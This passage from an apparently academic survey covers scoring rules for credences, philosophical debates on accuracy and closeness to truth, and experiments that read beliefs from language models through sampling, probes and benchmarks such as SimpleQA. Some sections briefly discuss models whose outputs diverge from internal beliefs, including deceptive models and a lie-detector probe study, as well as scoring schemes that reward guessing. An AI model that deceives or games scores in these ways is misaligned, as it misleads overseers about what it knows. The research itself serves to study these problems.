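where T(x) is 1 if the true value is at most x and 0 if it isn't. The result is in the units of the quantity. When a system is certain of one value, the score is simply the size of its error. Suppose someone was born at the start of 1958. A system that is certain of 1955 scores 3 years, and one that is certain of 1957 scores 1 year. A system that spreads its credence evenly from 1950 to 1960 scores 1.73 years.

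An equivalent formula for the score explains this last figure. The score is the average distance of the belief from the truth, weighted by credence, minus half the average distance between two values drawn independently from the belief. For the evenly spread system this is 3.4 − 1.67. The first term is Tichý and Oddie's measure of closeness to the truth, with credences as the weights, and the subtracted term is credit for spreading credence out.

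The credit for spread makes the score proper. Average distance alone would encourage false certainty. For example, Y puts 0.6 on eight and 0.4 on ten. It would expect an average distance of 0.96 if it reported these credences, but only 0.80 if it claimed to be certain of eight. But the credit also means that a hedged belief can score better than a confident one that is closer to the truth.

### Oddie's argument

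Weighting all beliefs equally would have been the simplest way to make a Brier score reflect closeness to the truth. The philosopher James Joyce considered an objection about Copernicus, who thought that the Earth's orbit was circular, and Kepler, who thought it was elliptical. Both were wrong, since the Moon and the other planets pull the Earth slightly off an ellipse, but Kepler was closer. Joyce suggested that Kepler would score better because of the many other true beliefs that went with his error, such as that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies with the seasons.

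In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie tested this on a version of the weather example with two traits, where the weather is in fact hot and rainy. There are four complete descriptions and fifteen possible answers, including partial ones such as "hot" and "hot or dry". Someone certain of "hot and dry" and someone certain of "cold and dry" are each wrong about eight of the fifteen. With equal weights the two beliefs therefore tie, the same problem that made Popper's definition fail. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had proposed giving some answers more weight than others. This separates "hot and dry" from "cold and dry", but Oddie argues that no choice of weights respects closeness in general.

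Oddie's argument assumes a constraint that he calls Weak Proximity. If a belief spreads its credence over several complete answers, certainty in the one closest to the truth must be at least as accurate as that belief. Part of the proof also needs a principle called Substitution. When all the credence in one answer moves to another that had none, accuracy must improve if the new answer is closer to the truth, and stay the same if the two are equally close. He calls the combination of the two principles Strict Proximity.

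He also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of scores for individual propositions. He assumes that each of these gets worse as the credence moves away from the truth value, is the same for a credence of 0.3 in a truth as for 0.7 in a falsehood, and has a finite maximum.

The conflict appears when a belief is divided between two answers that are equally close to the truth. For example, "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" each contain one error. Weak Proximity requires certainty in "hot and dry" to be at least as accurate as a credence of one half in each answer.

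But a proper score must give a credence of one half less than half the maximum penalty. Someone who holds that credence could report 0 instead, and would then expect the maximum penalty half the time and none otherwise, which averages to half the maximum. An honest report must not have a higher expected penalty than that, and Oddie shows that it must have a strictly lower one. Under the Brier score, the penalty is a quarter of the maximum.

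Two other believers are certain, one of "hot and dry" and the other of "cold and rainy". On propositions where these two agree, the divided believer gets the same score as they do. On propositions where they disagree, such as "it is hot", one gets the maximum penalty and the other gets none, while the divided believer gets less than half the maximum. The divided believer therefore does better than the average of the other two. Since those two are equally far from the truth, they have the same score, so the divided believer does better than both.

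The only way to avoid this is to give zero weight to every proposition on which they disagree, including "hot" and "rainy". If the weights don't depend on which answer is true, the only informative propositions left are "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation. Scoring only those two violates Weak Proximity in a different comparison, between certainty in "hot and dry" and a belief divided between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry". If the weights do depend on which answer is true, Oddie assumes that propositions closer to the truth get more weight. "Hot" must then get more weight than "cold", which is impossible if both get zero.

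The effect can be large. With equal weights, certainty in "hot and dry" scores 0.53, while a credence of one third in each of the three false descriptions scores 0.35. The second belief has the better (lower) score even though a third of its credence is on "cold and dry", which is wrong about everything.

Oddie considers dropping some of his assumptions. Removing the finite maximum doesn't help, because scores without one typically give every certain false belief an infinite penalty, so "hot and dry" again ties with "cold and dry". He leaves open whether a score that isn't a weighted sum could work. *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that the main arguments for judging credences by their accuracy don't depend on the score being a sum. This makes the option easier to accept, but doesn't supply a score that meets Oddie's constraint.

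### The replies to Oddie

Most of the replies keep proper scores and reject the constraint. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, recommends a weighted sum:

total score = Σ (weight of proposition) × (score for the credence in it)

Evaluators can score each credence with any strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and choose the weights according to what they want to know. For weather, they would usually put most of the weight on the basic traits.

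Dunn denies that moving credence to the closest false answer always helps. Suppose it will be rainy and windy. One forecaster gives a third of her credence to "rain only", a third to "wind only" and a third to "neither", and another is certain of "rain only". The second forecaster is more accurate about rain but less accurate about wind, and Dunn thinks the second forecaster commits too heavily to one falsehood. The first forecaster also has the better Brier score for the two traits, 0.89 against 1, where lower is better. But the first forecaster's belief contains 1.33 errors on average, against 1 for the second. Dunn's verdict therefore depends on valuing hedging for its own sake, even when it takes a belief further from the truth.

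Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, makes this explicit. She argues that Oddie's constraint assumes nothing can matter except how much credence a belief gives to the truth and how close to the truth the rest of its credence lies. One can value closeness and also value spreading the remaining credence evenly. She defends this on practical grounds. If someone may have to bet on a falsehood at unknown odds, their expected loss is half the square of their credence in it. The expected loss is 0.5 for certainty in one falsehood, but only 0.25 in total for a credence of one half in each of two.

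Schoenfield's own constraint for numbers is weaker than Oddie's. It covers pairs of beliefs that are identical except that their credences in two numbers on the same side of the truth are swapped, as with X and Y, whose credences in nine and ten are swapped. The belief with the larger credence in the number nearer the truth must be more accurate. Schoenfield proves that the ranked probability score, which is a Brier score summed over "at most" statements, satisfies this constraint.

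The ranked probability score does not meet Oddie's constraint. When there are eight planets, a system that is certain of nine scores 1, while one that splits its credence equally between seven and nine scores a better 0.5. Both systems put all their credence one planet away from the truth, so Weak Proximity doesn't allow the split belief to score better. This can happen only when a belief has credence on both sides of the truth. If all the credence is on one side, concentrating it on the number nearest the truth never makes the score worse.

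Schoenfield also found that a belief that is plainly further from the truth can get a better score of this kind. Suppose one system gives 0.9 to six planets and 0.1 to seven, and another gives 0.9 to six and 0.1 to ten. The second system's 0.1 is on an answer that is two planets off instead of one, but its ranked probability score is better, at 1.64 against 1.81, because its belief is more spread out. An evaluator who wants to score closeness alone should find this more worrying than the tie-like case of seven and nine.

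Schoenfield proved her results for particular ways of measuring distance. McCutcheon's *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* (2020) extends the approach to every finite set of possible worlds with a distance between them. His score is a weighted sum of logarithmic scores, each calculated by treating one pair of answers as a single answer, with more weight for pairs that are closer together. When there are eight planets, treating "eight" and "nine" as one answer gives full credit for credence in nine. If each pair has a weight of 1/(1 + distance), X scores 0.98 and Y scores 1.06.

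McCutcheon proves that this score is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest report has the best expected score. It also satisfies a closeness constraint that applies on both sides of the truth. Suppose two beliefs differ only in how they divide the same total credence between two wrong answers. The score rates the belief that gives more to the nearer answer as more accurate, as long as it gives that answer no more than the other belief gives to the farther one.

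This holds only for beliefs that give the truth some credence. With three or more possible answers, a system that gives the truth zero credence gets an infinite score, so being certain that there are nine planets scores the same as being certain that there are nine billion. McCutcheon leaves open whether a score with a finite maximum could do the same job.

Mărginean also gives up Oddie's constraint, but sets the weights after the truth is known and scores only answers that exclude one another. This makes it easy to match almost any judgement about closeness. But, as Oddie had pointed out, weights that depend on the truth don't guarantee a proper score. Suppose the possible numbers of planets are seven, eight and nine, and a Brier score gives a weight of 1 to the true answer and to answers two planets off, and no weight to answers one planet off. If a system has a credence of one third in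 each answer, its expected score would be 0.52 if it reported this honestly, and 0.50, which is better, if it reported a half for eight and a quarter for each of the others.

Philosophers still disagree about whether spreading credence among falsehoods makes a belief more accurate. If it doesn't, Oddie's constraint is hard to reject and proper scores measure something other than accuracy. Some also question whether a score has to be proper. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* that valuing accuracy alone is in tension with accepting only strictly proper scores. But if an evaluator uses an improper score, a system could improve its expected score by misreporting its credences.

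### Ruling out a false theory

In *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson object that the Brier score can get worse when someone correctly rules out a false theory. Suppose theory A is true, and someone gives it a credence of 1/7 and gives 3/7 to each of B and C. Evidence then rules out C without favoring A or B over the other. The credences become 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, and the Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.13. This can happen over a wide range of starting credences, wherever the surviving false theory is much more plausible than the true one.

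Lewis and colleagues argue that this is common in the history of science. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors washed their hands. He thought that particles from corpses caused the disease, but the cause was microbes. They imagine a typical doctor of the time with a credence of 0.2 that hands carry the disease and 0.01 that microbes cause it. Accepting Semmelweis's evidence raises the doctor's credence in the true theory from 0.002 to 0.01, and in the false corpse theory from 0.198 to 0.99. The total Brier score over all sixteen propositions in their table worsens from 6.65 to 7.84.

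Dunn's weights solve this case. If only the two basic claims and their negations count, the score improves from 3.24 to 1.96, because the doctor is now right about hands. (The paper gives the starting figure as 3.27, but its own credences yield 3.24.)

The weights don't help with Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light in air and water. Physicists took it to refute Newton's particle theory of light and support Huygens's wave theory. The later photon theory combines features of both. Lewis and colleagues start with a credence of 0.4 in each of the older theories, 0.196 in neither, and 0.004 in the combination. Ruling out Newton's theory worsens the score for the basic claims from 1.42 to 2.19. They conclude that either the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy or accuracy isn't the only thing that makes a belief better.

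The Foucault result is only partly due to hedging. The average number of errors in the belief also rises, from 1.19 to 1.32, because a third of the credence ends up on "neither". Physicists had better evidence after the experiment, but on these figures their beliefs were further from the truth. The same could happen to a language model that reads an accurate document and revises its credences correctly. Lewis and colleagues reject this defense of the score because they think it makes too many scientific advances look like setbacks.

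The logarithmic score of the true answer always improves when someone rules out a false answer and keeps their credences in the remaining answers in proportion, because their credence in the truth rises. But the score ignores how close the false answers are to the truth. Dunn describes a believer considering three true claims, who gives credence 0.8 to the description that is wrong only about the first claim and 0.19 to the one that is wrong only about the other two. When the believer learns that the first claim is true, their credence in each of the other two falls from 0.81 to 0.03. The logarithmic score still improves, because their credence in the full truth rises from 0.003 to 0.016.

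### What to choose before scoring

An evaluator has to choose the partition of answers, the distance between them and the weights, and each choice can change a ranking.

The partition determines which errors affect the score. If the listed answers are "seven", "eight" and "more than eight", X and Y tie even on the ranked probability score, at 0.16 each. The ordinary ranked probability score also counts steps along the list, whatever their size. In a list that runs "eight, nine, nine billion", where eight is the truth, nine is one step away and nine billion is two. The continuous version uses the numerical distance between answers, but a single answer of nine billion could dominate the results of a whole test.

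The numerically closest answer is not always the best one. Schoenfield describes a host planning a game for which guests must pair up. If fifteen people come, an estimate of thirteen is more useful than one of fourteen, because thirteen is also odd. Mărginean imagines a house whose occupants have ninety legs between them, two each. An answer of ninety-four seems better than ninety-one, which is impossible because it is odd. Romania's national day marks a union that took place in 1918, and Mărginean suggests that 1859 may be a better wrong answer for the year than 1929. Although 1929 is closer, 1859 was the year of another union that Romanians might plausibly celebrate.

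Weights can have unintended effects. Schoenfield shows that giving equal weight to every range of numbers, such as "seven to nine" or "nine to ten", favors answers at the ends of the scale, because they belong to fewer ranges. If the possible answers run from seven to ten and the truth is seven, certainty in nine and certainty in ten get the same score, even though nine is closer, because each is wrong about six of the ten ranges. Using "at most" statements instead of ranges avoids this problem.

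Leaving propositions out can also hide differences. A system that gives a probability of one half to "hot and rainy" and one half to "cold and dry" has the same credences in "hot" and "rainy" as a system that gives a quarter to each of the four combinations. If only those two traits are scored, both systems get the same score, even though only the first treats heat and rain as correlated. Dunn therefore gives every proposition at least a small weight. The evaluator should fix these weights before seeing the answers, to keep the score proper and to avoid choosing weights that happen to favor one system.

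## Experiments on what a model believes

Every scoring rule assumes that the credences are already known. Researchers can get honest credences from people by offering them bets or by paying them according to a proper score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the money. Evaluators have to rely on its answers, its probabilities or its internal activity instead. These often disagree, so the same model can get very different scores depending on which one they use.

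### Three ways of reading a belief

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator can take the most likely token each time, which gives a single answer, or ask the question many times and draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If 700 of 1,000 sampled answers to "How many planets are there?" are "eight", the evaluator can treat 0.7 as the model's credence that there are eight.

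Sampling requires only the model's answers, so it works even when a company keeps the model's internals private. But the answers can change with the wording of the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) therefore distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a passage like those it was trained on. To know the fact, it must also answer differently worded questions, including reversed ones, such as which book a given author wrote instead of who wrote a given book.

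Evaluators can also work with the probabilities directly. The likelihood of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "Volvo" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "Buses" 0.5, the likelihood of "Volvo Buses" is 0.1. Long answers get low likelihoods because their products include more probabilities, so evaluators often use the geometric mean per token, here 0.32. Likelihood also depends on phrasing, since correct answers such as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" split the probability between them.

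In another method, called P(True), an evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the credence. An evaluator can also ask the model to state a number, such as "80 per cent". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried this on several scales and found that it worked poorly for their factual questions.

A model's expressions of doubt can be unrelated to the probabilities it computes. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on 92 real and invented historical events. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, was 2.39 times higher for the invented events. Yet the model expressed more doubt on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, because classical writers express doubt as a rhetorical convention.

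The third method is a probe. An evaluator collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model, and records the numbers at one stage of the computation (a layer), usually at the last token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output close to the labels. The evaluator then tests the probe on new statements.

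### Comparing two framings of a claim

The likelihood a model assigns to a sentence reflects how ordinary the sentence sounds as well as whether the model treats it as true. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by computing a claim's likelihood twice, once after "The following statement is factually true:" and once after "The following statement is factually false:". An odd phrase lowers both likelihoods, so much of its effect cancels out in the comparison.

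They subtract the logarithm of the "false" likelihood from that of the "true" one, divide by the number of tokens, and average over five wordings of the framings. Bayes' rule suggests how to turn the result into a credence:

credence = σ(average difference per token + log(share of true claims / share of false claims))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a ten-token claim has a log-likelihood of −19 after the "true" framing and −21 after the "false" one. The difference is 0.2 per token. If the evaluator assumes that half of all claims are true, the last term is zero and the credence is 0.55.

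The experiment used 48,680 statements in eight languages and 12 pairs of models, with one model in each pair fine-tuned to follow instructions. It compared the method with P(True) and with a normalised version of P(True), which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Neither version requires the model to state a number.

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | Separation |
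|---|---|---|---|
| Two framings | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |
| P(True) | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |

Calibration error here is the average of absolute rather than squared gaps over ten bands of credence. Separation is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The two framings gave better-calibrated credences than P(True), but separated true claims from false ones no better than the normalised version. Their Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 a system would get by always answering 0.5. Calibration improved partly because dividing by length pushes credences towards 0.5. Without that division, the ten-token claim would get a credence of 0.88. Srey and colleagues acknowledge the problem for Hindi and Thai, where calibration error was only about 0.06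 but separation was weak.

The formula also requires the share of claims that are true. If only a tenth are, the credence in the example drops from 0.55 to 0.12. When the researchers varied this share between 10 and 90 per cent but kept assuming that half the claims were true, calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04. However, an evaluator trying to find out how often a model is wrong usually doesn't know that share.

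Normalised P(True) separated claims better than the two framings on models without instruction tuning (0.78 against 0.74), but the two framings did better on instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format (0.65 against 0.55).

### Whose belief does a probe find?

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original statements.

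*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) trains a probe without true-or-false labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, it trains a probe to make this penalty small:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

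The first part is zero when the two credences add up to 1, as probability requires. The second part keeps the probe from assigning one half to both answers. The method assumes that a model's knowledge satisfies these conditions and that few other features of its internal activity do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this idea is mistaken. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It could give "yes" a credence of 1 and "no" a credence of 0 when the number is even, and do the reverse when it is odd. Its penalty would then be zero, even though its credences don't depend on which answer is true.

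The proof shows that such probes are possible but not that training would find them. To test whether it would, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

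In another version, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, Alice answered example questions correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the same wrong answers she would on new texts about companies, although the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

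A model's own beliefs are hard to score because a model that predicts internet text well also needs to keep track of what different people think, and their opinions can be as consistent as its own. Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, argued in 2022 that a model would have only a few features this consistent, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues answer that there are probably many, for political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people.

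They also admit that the Alice result has a simpler explanation. Her opinion and the proposed answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only detect whether the two words match. If so, the experiment still shows that the probe found something other than the model's own judgement of the review, but it doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

One way around the problem is to train the probe on labelled examples, which worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But people write the labels, so if they share a misconception, training rewards the probe for reproducing it. Another approach is to test probes on models that give false answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which probes recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. Those probes can't have been copying the output,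 but they could still have found the view of some well-informed speaker.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which a suspect is shown the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method uses a model's internal states to identify which of several answers it recognises, without needing answers labelled as true. Across eight models, it identified the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it could give, but fell to the level for questions it couldn't answer when researchers had removed the relevant knowledge. This ties the signal to something stored in the model.

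But a model can also recognise a familiar falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disturbed models' internal states and found that the parts needed for correct answers were also needed for false answers based on strong associations. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be such an error. The paper concludes that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether that information is true. This is a smaller problem for scoring beliefs than for detecting errors, because a stored falsehood may be what the model believes.

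### Conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and no single condition is enough.

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly match the truth on simple, settled questions that the model ought to get right. This doesn't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners", which coincide on such questions.
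- **Coherence.** Rephrasing a sentence should not change the belief, and belief in a sentence should rule out belief in its negation. An evaluator can check this without knowing the truth, for instance about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But a speaker's opinions can be coherent too.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction corresponding to truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.
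- **Use.** The model should rely on the state to produce its output. If researchers alter the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. This is hard to test in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief differently.

The accuracy condition can make an evaluation circular. If an evaluator tries many probes, keeps the one that best matches the truth, and uses it to score the model on the same questions, the model will look more accurate than it is. The evaluator should choose the probe on easy questions and apply it to different ones, but this is safe only if the state is also uniform.

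### Allowing for neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) rejects three assumptions behind earlier probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so that whatever isn't true must be false, but a model may have no information either way. The second is that human labels show what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no belief about it. The third is that the signal is found at the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", the last token is the full stop, which comes after the claim is complete.

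Their probe examines every token in a statement. Training picks out the tokens that carry the strongest signal, but only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The method trains separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither", and combines their outputs into three probabilities. A further step, conformal prediction, turns these into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. A set with two labels means the probe can't distinguish between them for that statement.

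The researchers tested 16 models on about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For statements that were neither true nor false, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these as true or false. Asking the models directly also worked badly, because they tended to overuse one label. The new probe did better, including on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites.

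They also tested something close to Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. They shifted a model's internal state along the "true" direction just before the end of a statement, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the new probe and 0.16 for a simple two-way probe. An older probe reached 0.41 but transferred poorly to new subjects, so influence on the output doesn't by itself identify a belief.

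The "neither" result is less secure. A probe could learn to detect strange words such as "Staakess" rather than the model's ignorance, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation. A better test would use real but obscure towns. The probe also learns "true" and "false" from human labels, so it only partly avoids the second assumption. The distinction still matters for scoring, because a single credence of 0.5 doesn't show whether a model has balanced evidence or none.

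### Do norms for credences apply?

Requiring coherence assumes that something is wrong with incoherent beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet these norms, while a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it.

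They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, while other mental states are not. For example, it is fine to imagine that one is the head chef of a French restaurant, but believing it is a mistake if it isn't true. In a model that has only learned to predict text, the function of internal states is to improve predictions. A simple but false picture of the world would serve that function if it predicted the text best. On this view, such a model may represent the world but has no beliefs, so norms for beliefs and credences don't apply to it.

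Hofweber and colleagues think chatbots are different because their developers train them further on human ratings. If the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what a chatbot's internal states are for. The researchers therefore think coherence norms apply to some models and not others, and propose measuring strength of belief from next-token probabilities.

Herrmann and Levinstein give less weight to what a system was trained to do. They note that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans still track the truth in some matters because it helps them reproduce. This answers the claim that text predictors can't track truth, but Hofweber and colleagues don't make that claim. The remaining dispute is whether a state that tracks truth only as a means to something else is a belief.

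Herrmann and Levinstein also say that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. This weakens the contrast between chatbots and text predictors, since raters can reward only what seems true to them.

An evaluator can compute a Brier score without settling whether the norms apply to the model, as one could for a barometer that displayed a chance of rain. But the dispute affects what incoherent results mean. They may show a fault in the model if the norms apply, but otherwise they show only that the numbers don't behave like credences.

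### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

Gekhman and colleagues measured how much estimates of a model's knowledge depend on the scoring method. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. This definition works with any scoring method, so they could compare several on the same model. They say that a model has hidden knowledge when a probe ranks answers better than any method based on output probabilities.

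Their example question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores for one model, Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Likelihood per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
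| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Measurements of the same model's knowledge of the same fact therefore range from 0.25 to 1. Even the perfect score doesn't mean the probe's numbers are good credences, since the probe gives "Volvo", a correct answer, only 0.08.

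The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The probe found more knowledge than any other method for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

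The probe may be detecting something other than the model's own knowledge, such as which questions are easy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared how well a model's own internal states and those of other models predict whether the model's answers are correct. The model's own states had an advantage of only about 5 per cent on factual questions where the models disagreed, and none on mathematics. This is less of a problem for Gekhman and colleagues' design, because they rank answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question doesn't vary.

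Hidden knowledge is harder to reconcile with the use condition. If a model ranks an answer first internally but never gives it, that ranking has little visible influence on what the model says. Evaluators should give the ranking little weight when predicting the model's answers, and more when judging what better training or prompting could bring out.

The choice can also change which model looks best. Gekhman and colleagues compared the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model picked its most likely token at each step, when the probe chose among the sampled answers, and when the probe chose from a list that always included the correct answer.

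| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Probe, sampled answers | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Probe, correct answer included | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

Gemma comes first on the ordinary test and last on the final one. Its initial lead over Llama is too small to mean much, especially since the questions differed slightly between models. But it goes from 3.9 percentage points ahead of Mistral on the ordinary test to 6.3 points behind on the final one.

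## Partial credit for short answers

The comparison of Gemma, Llama and Mistral counted each answer as correct or incorrect, as most tests of factual knowledge do. Other grading schemes give near misses some credit, or at least distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. The schemes often rank the same two models differently.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

TruthfulQA's truth score gives full marks to "I have no comment", so a model could get a perfect score by never answering. GPT-3, the largest model that Lin and colleagues tested, gave true answers 20 per cent of the time with the default prompt and 58 per cent of the time with a prompt instructing it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 per cent, so most of the gain came from answers that told the reader little or nothing.

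*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions whose answers are given one of three grades. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. Anything else is graded "not attempted", including refusals and true but incomplete answers.

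Suppose the question is when Barack Obama was born, and the reference answer is 4 August 1961. By these definitions "1961" is not attempted, while "5 August 1961" and "5 August 1861" are equally incorrect. Graders don't always follow the definitions. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions as a quality check, the automatic grader marked several incomplete answers as incorrect, such as a year where the question required a month and year. The lack of credit for closeness affects much of the test, because 33 per cent of the reference answers are dates and another 15 per cent are numbers.

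Wei and colleagues combined the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts a of n questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c/(n + a). Another guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if right, 2 to the numerator, so it raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4 per cent, so any guess with more than a 19 per cent chance of being right would raise its expected score.

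### Penalties for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues also suggest a score that doesn't have this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. The evaluator can set the penalty by deciding how confident a model should be before it answers. If that threshold is t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). A model whose credence in its best answer is p then has an expected score of

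p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less, so answering is better than declining only above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a credence of 0.8 then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a credence of 0.7 loses 0.2.

The table applies two penalties to SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 to a threshold of 0.9. The last two columns show points per 100 questions.

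| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | −13.6 | −168.0 |

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks last on accuracy but first with a penalty of 9, because it declined three quarters of the questions. A program that declined every question would score 0 and beat all four models under either penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, so they couldn't adjust to it.

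A single threshold shows only whether a model's credence is above or below it. Asking the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1 would show more. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns t, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. If the model answers whenever its credence is above t, its average score over all thresholds is

½ × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not) + ½ × (1 − Brier score of the credence)

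Half of the result is therefore ordinary accuracy, and the other half depends on how good the model's credences are.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

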